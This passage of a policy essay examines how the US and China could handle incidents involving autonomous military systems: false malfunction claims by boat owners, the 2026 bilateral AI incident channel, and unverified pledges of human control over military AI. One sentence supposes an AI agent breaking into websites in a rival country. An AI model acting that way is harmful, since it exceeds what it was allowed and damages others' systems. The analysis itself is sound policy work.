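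A reply within three minutes is also useless if the boat opens fire after one second. The agreement would need a rule about weapons, similar to the ban on aiming guns. For instance, it could require a boat under software control to keep its gun pointed away from crewed ships and never fire first. The frigate's crew can see where the gun points, but only the owner knows whether the software would fire first.

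### When the owner blames a malfunction

Suppose the boat rams the frigate and the boat's owner claims a steering fault. The surveys on machine errors suggest that this excuse might anger the victim, but a government that ordered the collision may still prefer the excuse to admitting an attack.

Suppose that a collision is equally likely to be deliberate or caused by a fault, and that owners always report a real fault but also claim one after 80% of deliberate collisions. By Bayes' theorem, the claim raises the probability of a real fault only from 50% to 56%. To discourage false claims, an agreement could require an owner who claims a fault to withdraw every boat of that type until engineers have corrected the problem. The other side could monitor the withdrawal by satellite. If owners then claim a fault after only 20% of deliberate collisions and 80% of those caused by a real fault, the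 claim raises the probability of a real fault to 80%. But owners would now conceal one real fault in five to keep their boats at sea.

Claims that a malfunction caused an incident become less believable when they are repeated. If a navy's autonomous boats develop a steering fault once in 1,000 hours on average, three or more faults in 200 hours near a rival's warships would happen by chance less than one time in 800. A shared software error could cause a cluster like this, but then the boats should also fail near their owner's ships. Navies could compare fault counts and operating hours at their regular meetings, as long as each side reports the hours honestly.

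### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States have begun with a more general arrangement. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two leaders had agreed to use its term. The two terms mean the same thing here. Neither text defines "incident", and a disagreement about that word would be more serious.

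Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an American proposal for mutual alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security, the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether such incidents would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would handle the alerts on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under either view, an uncrewed boat that turns across a frigate's bow without touching it might not prompt an alert.

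Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, since it can't warn a rival about something it hasn't heard of. Both governments would then need technical staff for the channel and an agreed threshold for using it. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An alert might reveal which networks an agent had reached or how the sender detected it.

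Deliberate acts pose the same problem here as at sea. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. The timing and content of an alert could help. If American officials warn China before anyone there has noticed an intrusion, and supply the addresses that Chinese engineers must block to end it, they give up whatever an attacker would have gained. Officials who explain only after the damage is done give up much less. Even a prompt alert doesn't prove that no attack is under way, because an attacker could sacrifice one operation to protect another.

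A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The 1972 agreement has an advantage here because naval officers who meet regularly to discuss minor collisions already know whom to contact after a serious one.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could reduce misreading even if nobody uses the alert line, because officials who know how the other side tests its models can better judge a claim of malfunction. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November,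 after a first round in September under Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng. It is unclear whether that round went ahead or what it produced.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had gone further in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports him giving two different standards, one that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other that "no major military operation" should start without a human. An air-defence system that fires automatically at one incoming missile would break the first standard but probably not the second.

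VOA reports that neither rule appeared in a written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. The only public evidence of the Shenzhen agreement is therefore an American official's description of a conversation. The Czech report also asks whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike.

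Governments can make such a promise easily, partly because it discloses no secrets. Outsiders can't verify it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise could still discourage one false excuse, because a government that has publicly promised human control over major operations can't blame software for a large attack without admitting that it broke its promise. It could, however, use that excuse for a collision between two boats, which nobody would call a major operation.

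Human involvement also doesn't guarantee that anyone has interpreted the machine's output correctly. People decided to fire at the Tornado, and Soviet leaders could have kept full control of their nuclear weapons in 1984 and still acted on VRYAN's score. Liao warns that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. To prevent that, the two governments would have to specify what the person must check before approving, and they have published no such requirement.
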